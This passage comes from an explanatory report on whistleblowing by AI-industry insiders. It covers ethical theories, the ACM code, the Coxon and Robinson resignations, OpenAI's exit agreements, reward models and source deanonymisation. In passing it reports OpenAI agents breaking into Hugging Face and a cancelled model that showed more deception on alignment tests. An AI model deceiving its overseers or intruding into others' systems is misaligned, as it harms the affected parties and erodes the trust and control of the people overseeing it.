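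*Silence as complicity and action as silence*, a philosophy article, discusses a person who knows that a colleague is sexually harassing students and does not report it. It argues that the person is complicit because they had an obligation to report and broke it. The map engineer's silence could make him complicit in the same way, but the argument assumes an obligation to report, and whether he has one is what he wanted to find out.

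Suppose a contractor at a staffing firm labelled drivers' chat messages "eager" or "reluctant", and the company used her labels to train the score. Her superior works for the staffing firm and may have no way to raise the matter with the client, so she will quickly run out of internal routes. She probably cannot keep copies of anything. De George would usually permit her to speak but rarely require it. Davis's theory looks stricter because her labels contributed to the wrong, but it applies only if she has a justified belief about what the labels are for. A company can therefore prevent its contractors from having this duty by not telling them what their work is for. The xAI annotators who handled requests for child sexual abuse material, by contrast, could see what was wrong in the material itself.

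Davis's theory covers only voluntary members of an organisation. It is debatable whether someone on a short contract who needs the income to pay rent is a voluntary member.

### The ACM code

Computing has no equivalent of a medical licence, so nobody can lose the right to train models through misconduct. The nearest thing to a common professional standard is the Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals. The ACM adopted the current version in 2018 and can expel members who break it, but a developer can have a full career without joining.

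Under the Code, computing professionals must report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm". If leaders do not act on the risk, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle. The Code also states that capricious or misguided reports can themselves do harm, so a professional should assess the situation carefully first. This is close to De George's position, with two differences. The duty to report covers internal reports and begins at signs of risk, well before there is proof of harm. On external disclosure, "may be necessary" is vaguer than anything in De George and could mean either a permission or a duty.

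The Code's more specific rule on confidentiality is that professionals should keep information confidential unless it is evidence of a violation of the law, of the organisation's rules or of the Code itself, in which case they should disclose it only to appropriate authorities. An engineer who took the pay formula to a labour regulator would easily satisfy this rule. One who took it to a newspaper would have to argue that journalists count as appropriate authorities, or that no authority would act. The Code has no rule on whether people who report a risk must give their name.

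Under its guidance on evaluating systems, professionals should take extraordinary care to identify risks in machine learning systems. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it frequently or not deploy it. An AI developer who knows that the company has stopped reassessing a model can point to this written standard instead of a private opinion.

### Trade secrets and accused managers

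Evidence about a frontier model can be dangerous in itself. A transcript in which a model gives working instructions for making a pathogen would convince an impartial observer, but it would also give the observer the instructions. Details of a training method might prove that the company cut a corner, but a competitor would pay for them. Ford's engineers, by contrast, could have given a reporter a photograph of a burnt-out test car without much risk to anyone but Ford.

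De George's evidence condition is easier to meet than it looks, because the evidence only has to be accessible. An insider can describe the test, its date and its result, and tell a regulator which file to demand, without removing the file.

Employers and employees may still disagree about which disclosures are acceptable. The Wall Street Journal reported on October 2, 2026 that three safety researchers had left OpenAI. OpenAI responded that it had ended its relationship with three people who had handled sensitive information outside its procedures. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese news report, Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, thought this explanation insufficient. Achiam did not want safety researchers to have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but he thought the type of information was crucial to whether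 the dismissals were justified. He is right that the type matters, since a recipe for training a model and a record of a failed safety test may both be marked confidential. OpenAI did not say in its statement which of these, if either, the three had handled.

Internal routes cause a different problem when they lead to the people responsible. An annotator who objected to the passages about children in Meta's chatbot rulebook would have taken her complaint up to people who, according to the document, had already approved those passages. De George partly allows for this, since the annotator need only use as many internal routes as is reasonable. A research guide from EBSCO, citing a 1992 article by Robert Larmer, gives two clearer exceptions. An employee may go outside the company first if someone is in immediate danger, or if an internal report would give the employer a chance to hide the evidence.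 Hidden evidence is a real risk in software, where a company can change a system prompt in minutes. Shane Jones, by contrast, lost little evidence by complaining to Microsoft first, because he could reproduce the image generator's pictures at any time.

### Coxon, Robinson and warnings about an industry

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, and announced it on X. Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, and had joined from OpenAI four months earlier. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his charge that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people and improves itself. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people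 overnight and that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

Many people called Coxon a whistleblower, including The Korea Times in its headline *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*. Coxon rejects the label. He told Hindustan Times, in *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, that he was not revealing company secrets, only repeating in public what AI researchers discuss in private. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared it would under pressure.

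The label fits Coxon only if he disclosed something. He believes the race between AI companies is dangerous, and racing is conduct that someone could disclose, but everybody already knew about it. The nearest he came to a disclosure was his claim, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and express fear privately. If an executive gave investors or legislators a rosier account than he believed, that could be deception. But Coxon named nobody, and some of his colleagues were open about their fears. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic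 was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Warnings like these are hard to fit to De George's first condition, which is about harm that a company "will" do. One could replace certainty with expected harm, the probability multiplied by the number of people hurt. A 1 percent chance of killing 1,000 people then counts as ten deaths. But a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people counts as 8,000, so anybody who thinks extinction even remotely possible has met the condition, and it no longer separates serious concerns from far-fetched ones. The judgment then depends on the evidence for the probability. Ford could use crash tests to estimate how often fuel tanks would burn, but there are no past superintelligences from which to estimate the chance of extinction. Coxon later told the New York City Council that loss of control was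 "more likely than not" on the current path, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but condemned such predictions as irresponsible.

Coxon had no evidence that would settle that dispute for an impartial observer, so under De George's conditions he was permitted to speak but had no duty to. As far as anyone knows, he had not exhausted the internal routes, but that hardly counts against him, since no manager at Anthropic could have ended a race among several companies. A person who reveals no confidential information also needs less justification for speaking.

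Davis's theory fits Coxon better. Exposing people to a grave risk without their consent can be wrong even if nothing happens, just as driving home drunk is wrong even if the driver arrives safely. Coxon had helped to build the models, and he objected that companies were making this gamble for everyone else. That is a complaint about wrongdoing, and it does not depend on whether his estimate of the odds is right.

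David Robinson was better placed to disclose something specific, because he had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 frontier model launches and helped draft its Preparedness Framework. On October 3, 2026, he published an essay in The Atlantic announcing that he had quit. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and was "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought necessary. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he mainly criticized "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appear. He wanted the kind of redundancy found in nuclear power and aviation.

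Part of this is testimony, because an outsider could not know how the work felt. But the incidents he used as evidence were already public, including the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. His central claim is a judgement that the company's method is wrong for this technology, which could be correct even if no employee had broken a rule. If he had alleged that a particular report went out before the tests were complete, that would have been a disclosure of misconduct in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI would have had to respond with the dates of the report and the tests.

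OpenAI answered the general charge in equally general terms, saying that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that on September 28 the company cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly on alignment tests and shown more deception. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a launch, but it doesn't answer Robinson's argument that the approach makes periodic failures inevitable and that these failures get worse as models improve.

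According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, Robinson also thought the pace of work made it nearly impossible to change the company's thinking from inside. That is a reasonable ground for going public about its culture, although a critic could reply that, as a senior member of the safety staff, he had more influence than almost anyone who stayed.

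### The dispute over anonymity

Neither warning would have worked anonymously. An unsigned post claiming that AI researchers fear extinction would have been one of thousands, because the warning's force depended on who was speaking and what he had given up. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, though he kept his equity in OpenAI. The Meta rulebook did not need a named source, since anyone could read what it permitted.

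The philosopher Frederick Elliston defended anonymous whistleblowing in "Anonymity and Whistleblowing", a 1982 article in the Journal of Business Ethics. He argued that people can assess an accusation by its evidence and that those who sign their names may suffer unfairly for it. Many writers on ethics distrusted unsigned accusations. Sissela Bok had argued shortly before that open accusation is fairer to the people criticised than secret denunciation, especially when the information is personal.

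Fairness to the accused is a serious objection to anonymity when a charge concerns one person and rests on someone's word. An unsigned letter might claim that a research director told his team to delete a bad test result. He cannot ask how the writer knows, point out that she was on leave that week or show that the two of them had quarrelled. Defenders of anonymity reply that a tip only starts an inquiry and that the right to face one's accuser applies at trial. That reply is weaker inside a company, where the director may lose his job after an inquiry, without any trial. If the letter includes the message in which he gave the order, he can contest the message without knowing who sent the letter. Meta answered Reuters about the rulebook in this way.

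Anonymity also makes it less risky to act out of malice, though a malicious source can still be telling the truth. Somebody who signs a false accusation risks dismissal and a lawsuit, while the author of an unsigned one risks little, as the fabricated document about food delivery showed in 2026. This objection applies mostly to strict anonymity. In a confidential disclosure, lying is riskier because the reporter or lawyer can check where the source works, ask about grudges and refuse to go on.

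Elliston's point about evidence is strongest for claims that others can test, such as claims about the contents of a file, a chatbot's response to a prompt or a number in a database, but it is weak for testimony. If an unnamed person says that a safety team felt pressure to approve a model, readers need to know whether this person sat in the meetings, and the answer may identify the source. Even a genuine document can mislead readers who don't know whether the company adopted it.

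The argument that anonymity protects speakers from punishment depends on how easily they can be punished. Tesla dismissed Lukasz Krupski the month after he reported to regulators. A staffing firm can stop giving a contractor shifts without explanation, while Coxon had already resigned and had far less to fear from Anthropic. Anonymity also shields people who deserve a penalty, such as someone who invents a charge or publishes a dangerous method for no good reason, so the argument supports protection only from unfair reprisals.

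A safe way to speak anonymously also affects the duty to speak. De George made that duty depend on whether the employee's sacrifice is reasonable, so the prospect of losing her career is a weaker excuse if she can send the file without her name. But recipients may be less willing to believe an anonymous report, which would lower the chance of success, and the duty depends on that too. The duty probably survives if she has a document, because anonymity then reduces her credibility only a little, but it may not if she has only her memory of a conversation.

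Under Davis's theory, the developer must reveal what she knows but need not identify herself. An anonymous disclosure can be enough if it ends her part in the wrong. If the company ignores the story and she keeps maintaining the pay formula to stay anonymous, she is still helping to underpay drivers.

Her internal complaints can also identify her. De George wants her to tell her manager first and then go further up, and by then several people know that she objects to the formula. When an unsigned story about it appears, they will suspect her first. An internal channel that accepts unsigned reports would ease the conflict, but only if the report leaves out details that she alone would know.

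## Why insiders speak or stay silent

An insider can be sure she ought to speak and still keep quiet because she expects to lose her job and perhaps most of her savings. Researchers know little about how people make this choice, since those who keep quiet rarely leave a record. Beri and Baker (2026) studied people who did speak in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, hoping to help governments design an office to receive reports about AI companies.

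### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. The researchers typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews and press reports, and filled in 58 fields, such as whether the person had taken part in the wrongdoing and whom they told first. They marked a field as unclear when they could not establish the answer, so many of their results are ranges. For example, at least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers, and possibly as many as 20, suffered retaliation (57 to 67 percent).

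| What Beri and Baker recorded | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motive | at least 87% |
| Grudge | at least 33% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| First report inside the organisation | 50% |
| First report to an outsider | 50% |
| Last report to an outsider | at least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |

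Beri and Baker found a moral motive in 26 of the 30 cases and could not tell in the other four. They compared whistleblowers' own accounts with other people's, because anyone talking to a reporter would rather seem principled than vengeful. But they did not rule out a moral motive in any case, so the moral figure cannot be used to distinguish whistleblowers from everybody else. The financial figure is weak evidence of how many people would respond to a reward, because only four of the 30 reported through a legal process that could have paid them.

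The 13 percent figure for anonymity is almost certainly too low for whistleblowers in general, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, because someone who stays anonymous is hard to put on a list of notable whistleblowers. If half of all whistleblowers stayed anonymous, and those who gave their names were six times as likely to become famous, only one famous case in seven, or 14 percent, would be anonymous. The sample is also small. Even if the lists were representative, four cases out of 30 would be compatible with a true share of about 5 to 30 percent. Two of the four people who sought anonymity, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. Both had leaked US government secrets.

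A sample of people who all spoke, and whose reports all had some success, also cannot show what makes people speak. That would require comparing them with colleagues who knew the same facts and kept quiet. If nine in ten of those colleagues were just as troubled, moral conviction would not explain the difference. Beri and Baker noted what they could about such colleagues but found the data too sparse to publish. The sample also cannot show how often fear keeps people silent. Among the 18 whistleblowers for whom they could tell, 13 had worried about retaliation, but the sample excludes anyone whom that worry stopped from speaking.

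The people in the sample also differ from AI researchers. Their average age was 45, and most worked for organisations with more than 10,000 employees. The retaliation figure may be too high for insiders in general, since a dismissal makes a case more newsworthy. Still, whistleblowers do seem to suffer strain. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

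### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's treatment of departing staff offers a rare view of people who kept quiet, because many of them faced the same demand. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes how the company pressed them to sign very broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements or lose their vested equity. The agreements barred criticism of OpenAI indefinitely.

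Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in 2024, and wrote about it on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. According to AIWI, he risked nearly $2 million, 85 percent of his family's net worth. Most people signed. AIWI, relying on a LessWrong post, estimates that more than 500 former employees are bound for life. The figure is rough, and many of them may have had nothing critical to say, but a company that collects hundreds of such signatures will silence some people who did.

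Vox journalist Kelsey Piper made the practice public in May 2024. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* describes a case from Piper's reporting in which a departing employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him it could prevent him from selling it, which is nearly equivalent for shares in a private company.

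OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that he had not known about the threat. Business Insider reported that Vox then published incorporation papers, signed by Altman in April 2023, that gave the company power to take vested equity back. His signature proves that he could have known, but not that he did, because people sometimes sign long legal documents without reading them.

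OpenAI apologised, promised not to enforce the agreements, and told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. If that is right, neither Kokotajlo nor anyone else who refused lost anything in the end. The threat had worked for years without the company carrying it out, and it stopped working after one employee accepted the risk and a journalist obtained the documents.

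OpenAI's restrictions on selling shares lasted a little longer. Newsio (2024), reprinting a CNBC story, reports that former employees usually had to wait months longer than current staff to join the company's share sales, and that in at least two sales they could sell no more than $2 million each while current staff could sell $10 million. The earlier rules also penalised people who had joined competitors, according to Fortune (2024). In June 2024 OpenAI announced that current and former employees would take part on equal terms.

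### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders and ten other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it, so that employees are among the few people who can hold them accountable. They asked the companies to commit to four things:

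1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
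4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories' last request was that employees remain free to go to the public until an adequate anonymous process exists. They accepted that once it does, people should use it first and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. De George's conditions for disclosure also put internal reporting before going public, though he did not ask that the internal route be anonymous.

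The third and fourth requests depend on the distinction between trade secrets and confidential information, which Saunders explains in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. Trade secrets are information that would help another organisation copy a system and take away the company's advantage. Confidential information is anything that is not public, including internal discussions and safety measures of no commercial value. Under the letter's terms, a company could punish someone who published its training methods, but not someone who revealed a failed safety test after the board had ignored it.

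The signatures are evidence of what the signatories feared. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at either company. Two former OpenAI employees also signed anonymously, perhaps because they still held shares or depended on people who worked there.

### Shares, visas and a small job market

The sums have grown since Kokotajlo left. OpenAI's stock-based pay averages about $1.5 million per employee across about 4,000 staff, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. In October 2025 the company let more than 600 current and former employees sell shares worth $6.6 billion, an average of nearly $11 million each. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that about 75 people sold the maximum of $30 million,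 and that sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years. These conditions affect both whether and when people speak. An employee who has a worrying test result and can sell shares in the spring has a strong reason to wait until summer to disclose it.

Some of this leverage may weaken. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic planned to go public in November and that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, had done so in June. After a company goes public, former employees who hold shares can eventually sell them through any broker and no longer need an invitation to sell. Unvested shares still keep people in their jobs, though Jacobs reports that OpenAI has loosened this tie for new staff by ending the rule that they must work six months before any equity vests.

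Foreign employees who speak out may lose their right to live in the United States as well as their income. Many are on an H-1B visa, which requires an employer to sponsor them. If they lose the job, they normally have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. Realtid's *OpenAI:s löner avslöjade*, a Swedish report on salaries, found from visa filings that OpenAI was still recruiting abroad although the US government had introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B applications. A dismissed engineer who had to go home could therefore be expensive to bring back. This may well keep some people quiet, but evidence is lacking, and immigration status is not among the five deterrents that Beri and Baker recorded. They do suggest offering foreign whistleblowers the S visa, which the United States grants to people who help with criminal investigations.

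Beri and Baker also argue that whistleblowers in AI have more to lose because the industry is so tight-knit. Senior researchers in San Francisco tend to know one another, and a manager at one company may have shared an office with the hiring manager at the next. But these companies also compete fiercely for the same people. Meta hired more than 20 employees away from OpenAI, and Mark Zuckerberg offered some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A well-known scientist with a reputation for outspokenness could probably still find work. An annotator has no such market to turn to if a staffing firm stops calling. Lukasz Krupski did not have one either, and although he won his case against Tesla, he is still unemployed, according to AIWI. Founding an organisation is one way to keep working when few employers will hire a whistleblower, and three of the six named whistleblowers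 in AIWI's collection did so.

### Agreements that no court would enforce

A non-disclosure agreement can keep someone quiet even if it has no legal force. In *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, most of the specialists interviewed explained how this happens. Courts will probably refuse to enforce a very broad agreement against someone who reports wrongdoing to the government, but an employee who signed one may not know that. If she says nothing because the agreement forbids it, no court considers the clause, and the company can go on using it.

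Two of the specialists told GAO that lawyers' fees may deter employees who only want to find out what their agreement allows. Even an employee who knows what hers allows may worry about being sued, because she would spend months and a lot of money on her defence even if the company lost. Bullock and Arnold make the same point. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, treats agreements that impede reports to it as violations in themselves, but no such rule covers AI safety in general.

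*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites GAO as finding that sweeping agreements discourage reporting. GAO interviewed six organisations that help whistleblowers or advise employers, selected partly through referrals, but did not measure how many people kept quiet. Staff at these organisations meet people who sought advice despite being frightened by an agreement, and seldom meet those who never asked. They can therefore describe well how agreements discourage reporting, but not how often this happens.

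### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister was the OpenAI vice president in charge of product policy, whose team writes the rules for how people may use the company's products. Before OpenAI fired her, she told colleagues that she opposed "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT feature that would let adults have erotic conversations, and that she feared it would harm users. She also believed that the company's measures against child exploitation were not effective enough and that it could not reliably keep adult content away from teenagers. Mint's *OpenAI executive who opposed ‘adult mode’ fired for sexual discrimination*, a Wall Street Journal story, attributes this to people familiar with her remarks.

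OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The company told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokeswoman praised her contributions and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

Both accounts fit the public facts. A company that wanted to get rid of a critic could look for a complaint against her, but a company would also have to deal with a serious complaint against a critic. It is also possible that she discriminated against the colleague but would have kept her job if she had supported the feature. Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern of silencing and write that almost nobody can prove her dismissal was retaliation. That is true, but an outsider cannot rule out retaliation either.

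Retaliation is less likely if the colleague complained before she objected to adult mode, unless managers waited to act on the complaint until she became inconvenient. It also matters whether whoever decided to dismiss her knew of her objections, and how OpenAI treated other managers who faced similar accusations. Other employees had also raised concerns about adult mode. If they all kept their jobs, that would support the company's account, although a company might punish only the most senior critic.

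Nearly all this evidence is in OpenAI's personnel files, and some of it concerns a colleague with a claim to privacy. A lawsuit could force the company to produce it, but most disputes of this kind settle or never reach court, so employees must judge their own risk without it. Someone at OpenAI who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Beiermeister lost her job for speaking has reason to keep quiet about their own objections, even if the company did nothing wrong. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed later that year predicted the same effect on their colleagues, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

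### A model of the decision

These considerations fit into a simple model. An insider who weighs only the consequences would speak if

*pV* + *R* > *qL*

Here *p* is the probability that her disclosure changes something, *V* is what that change is worth to her in dollars, and *R* is the reward she can expect. The probability of retaliation is *q*, and *L* is what she would lose from it.

Suppose an insider has $2 million in equity, as Kokotajlo did, and would lose it all if her employer retaliated. If she puts the risk of retaliation at 60 percent, which is within Beri and Baker's range, her expected cost is 0.6 × $2 million = $1.2 million. With no reward and a 20 percent chance of changing anything, she should speak only if the change is worth more than $6 million to her. Few people would pay that much to make a chatbot safer for others, so most who speak under these conditions must either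 have seen something very serious or not be making this calculation.

Suppose she also received a reward of 10 to 30 percent of the fine, the share that the SEC pays. On a $1 million fine, she would get $100,000 to $300,000, at most a quarter of her expected cost even if the fine were certain. The fine would have to be at least $4 million at the 30 percent rate, or $12 million at the 10 percent rate, for the reward alone to make up for the risk. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets fines of up to $1 million per violation and pays whistleblowers no share of them, so *R* is zero under that law. The SEC would not pay on such a fine either, because its programme covers only cases with sanctions above $1 million.

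Other changes would help her more than a reward of this size. If she could speak anonymously and cut the risk of retaliation to 20 percent, her expected cost would fall by $800,000, to $400,000. If instead the chance that her disclosure has an effect rose from 20 to 40 percent, she would need to value the resulting change at only $3 million to justify speaking. Anonymity can also make an effect less likely, which would offset part of its benefit.

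Doubt that anyone will act seems to be common. It was a concern for 12 of the 17 whistleblowers for whom Beri and Baker could determine this. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* describes how the doubt can arise. Staff took concerns about lax security to OpenAI's leaders and board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. In October 2026 US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions proved the programme was working. An employee who had complained in 2022 would probably conclude that complaining does not help.

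The $1.2 million figure could be too high or too low. It assumes that any retaliation costs her all her shares, but much of what Beri and Baker counted was harassment, and OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity. If she put the chance of losing all her shares at 10 percent, the expected loss on them would be $200,000. But people will pay more than the average loss to avoid a risk to most of what they own. Economists often represent this by assuming that each halving of someone's wealth hurts equally. On that assumption, a person with $2.35 million would pay about $1.6 million to avoid a 60 percent chance of losing $2 million of it.

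The model also leaves out how staying silent can affect the insider. An engineer who keeps maintaining a system that she believes is harming people may feel guilty for years, and Davis's theory implies that her guilt would be justified. If the harm becomes public later, she may have to explain why she said nothing. A person who feels this guilt strongly will speak even when the model's calculation favors silence, which may be why moral motives are so common among people who did speak.

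### Cash rewards and false reports

The argument for paying whistleblowers follows from the model: if speaking greatly harms the person who does it and the benefit goes to everybody else, too few people will speak. The SEC's programme is the main example. According to Bullock and Arnold, it has awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers since 2012. That averages about $5 million each, but a few very large awards raise the average and most recipients got much less. Beri and Baker also cite a 2023 review of experiments by Wallmeier, which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. The experiments support the basic idea, but laboratory participants don't risk their careers by reporting.

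Beri and Baker draw on a model by the economist Givati (2016) to decide how large the reward should be. In the model, the best reward increases with the company's gain from breaking the law and with what the whistleblower personally loses by reporting. Both are high in AI, so Beri and Baker suggest paying more than 10 to 30 percent unless the fines are large. They insist that the reward be smaller than the fine, because otherwise a company and an employee could agree to break the law, report it, pay the fine and share the difference.

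The usual objection to rewards is that they will attract false reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people, or about one for every 530 tips. Most of the unrewarded tips were not lies. Some came from people who misunderstood the law, some concerned cases that were too small, and some may lead to awards years later. But GAO reports that tips that do not qualify can delay work on those that do, both at the SEC and at the Internal Revenue Service, which rewards tips about tax fraud.

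Beri and Baker reply that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. A fine deters a company only to the extent that the company expects to pay more if it breaks the law than if it obeys. If lawbreakers pay a $10 million fine half the time and innocent companies pay it 2 percent of the time, breaking the law costs an extra $4.8 million on average. If false reports succeed so often that innocent companies pay 30 percent of the time, the difference shrinks to $2 million and the fine deters less. So a reward programme needs enough competent staff to reject bad tips. The reply is sound about deterrence, but it leaves out the people falsely accused, who may spend a year under investigation before the agency clears them.

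Another worry is that payment may deter people who would have spoken on principle, because colleagues may assume they did it for the money and a company's lawyers will certainly suggest it. Wallmeier found the experimental evidence on this conflicting. The pharmaceutical whistleblowers offer some reassurance, because they had filed lawsuits that entitled them to 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered and still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. But they were reporting their own motives, and nobody interviewed the people whom the prospect of payment had put off.

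The larger difficulty for AI is that a bounty is a percentage of a fine, and the Right to Warn signatories were worried mainly about risks that no law yet covered. An employee who reported one of those risks would have received no bounty, even if she was right. Protecting her equity would help her whether or not a law covered the risk. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding one sentence to federal law that would explicitly define taking back equity as retaliation.

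## How anonymity is kept and how it is lost

An employer looking for an anonymous source can start with everyone on the payroll and cross out the people who could not have known what the story reveals. The people who remain are the anonymity set. Anonymity is a matter of degree because the size of this set depends on who is looking. Newspaper readers may be unable to tell the source from thousands of colleagues, while her manager can think of only five other people who could have talked.

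### Measuring the anonymity set

If all *N* people in the set are equally likely to be the source, the remaining uncertainty is log₂ *N* bits. A yes-or-no question that rules out half the remaining suspects removes one bit, so an investigator with eight suspects needs three such questions to identify the source.

Suppose a newspaper reports that an AI company with 4,000 staff released a model after it failed a safety test.

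| What the story includes | People who fit | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| The company released the model despite a failed test | 4,000 employees | 12.0 bits |
| A quotation from the test report | 120 who opened the report | 6.9 bits |
| What an executive said about the report in a meeting | 30 of them who attended | 4.9 bits |
| A sentence that was in the report for only two days | 6 of those who opened it on those dates | 2.6 bits |

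The general claim doesn't help identify the source, but it persuades few people because anybody could make it up. The quotation, the executive's remark and the dated sentence make the story convincing, and together they remove more than nine of the 12 bits. If the newspaper left out the meeting, and a fifth of the 120 readers opened the report on those two days, 24 people would remain (4.6 bits). But the public would lose the best evidence that an executive knew about the failure.

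Suspects are seldom equally likely to be the source. If one of the six had argued against the release, a manager might put the chance that she is the source at 50 percent and give the other five 10 percent each. The uncertainty, now an average weighted by those chances, is still about 2.2 bits, but the manager's first guess would be right half the time. A company that does not care about fairness could also act without guessing, for example by taking all six off sensitive work.

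The process of elimination can also go wrong. If someone who attended the meeting described it to a friend, and the friend called the newspaper, none of the six was the source.

### What identifies a source

Access logs are often an employer's best evidence, since company systems commonly record who opened, downloaded or printed a file and when. An employee who opens a two-year-old report on Monday will stand out if a story about it appears on Friday. Drafts change from day to day, and some companies deliberately send slightly different copies to different people, so one quoted sentence can reveal which copy a reporter saw. Files also contain metadata, such as the account that created them or the time of the last edit.

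Investigators combined several of these traces to find Reality Winner, who leaked a secret US intelligence report in 2017. The news outlet had shown the government a copy, and creases in it suggested that somebody had printed the report and carried it out of the building. Logs showed that six people had printed it. One of them, Winner, had emailed the outlet from her work computer, although only to ask about a podcast.

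Facts that seem harmless individually can identify someone when combined. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an older finding that postcode, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87 percent of Americans. A news story that calls its source "a former employee who worked on testing and left this spring" reveals a similar combination of facts.

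Earlier complaints inside the company can also help identify an anonymous discloser. AIWI advises insiders to talk to a lawyer before making any internal complaint, because early advice determines which protections they have.

### OpenAI's searches for leakers

In February 2026, Stephanie Palazzolo of the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff were using a customised ChatGPT to find people who talked to the press. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, staff give the tool a news article, and it searches internal documents, email and Slack messages. It then identifies files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. Ben's Bites' *Source*, a short summary of Palazzolo's story, adds that the tool compares articles with access logs.

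This amounts to working out the anonymity set automatically. A language model can also match an article to a file the reporter has paraphrased, which keyword search does badly. But having access to a file is much weaker evidence than having opened it. In the invented company, 1,000 people might have had permission to read the test report that 120 opened.

The account comes from one unnamed person, and The Decoder's summary includes no response from OpenAI. It is also unclear whether the tool has ever caught anyone. AIWI nevertheless presents the story as established and describes the tool as part of a system meant to deter future disclosures. The tool may well frighten people, but AIWI offers no evidence that it was meant to.

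OpenAI was looking for leakers by early 2024. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* reports that the company advertised for an "insider risk investigator" around that time and, a few months later, fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner disputed the charge, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

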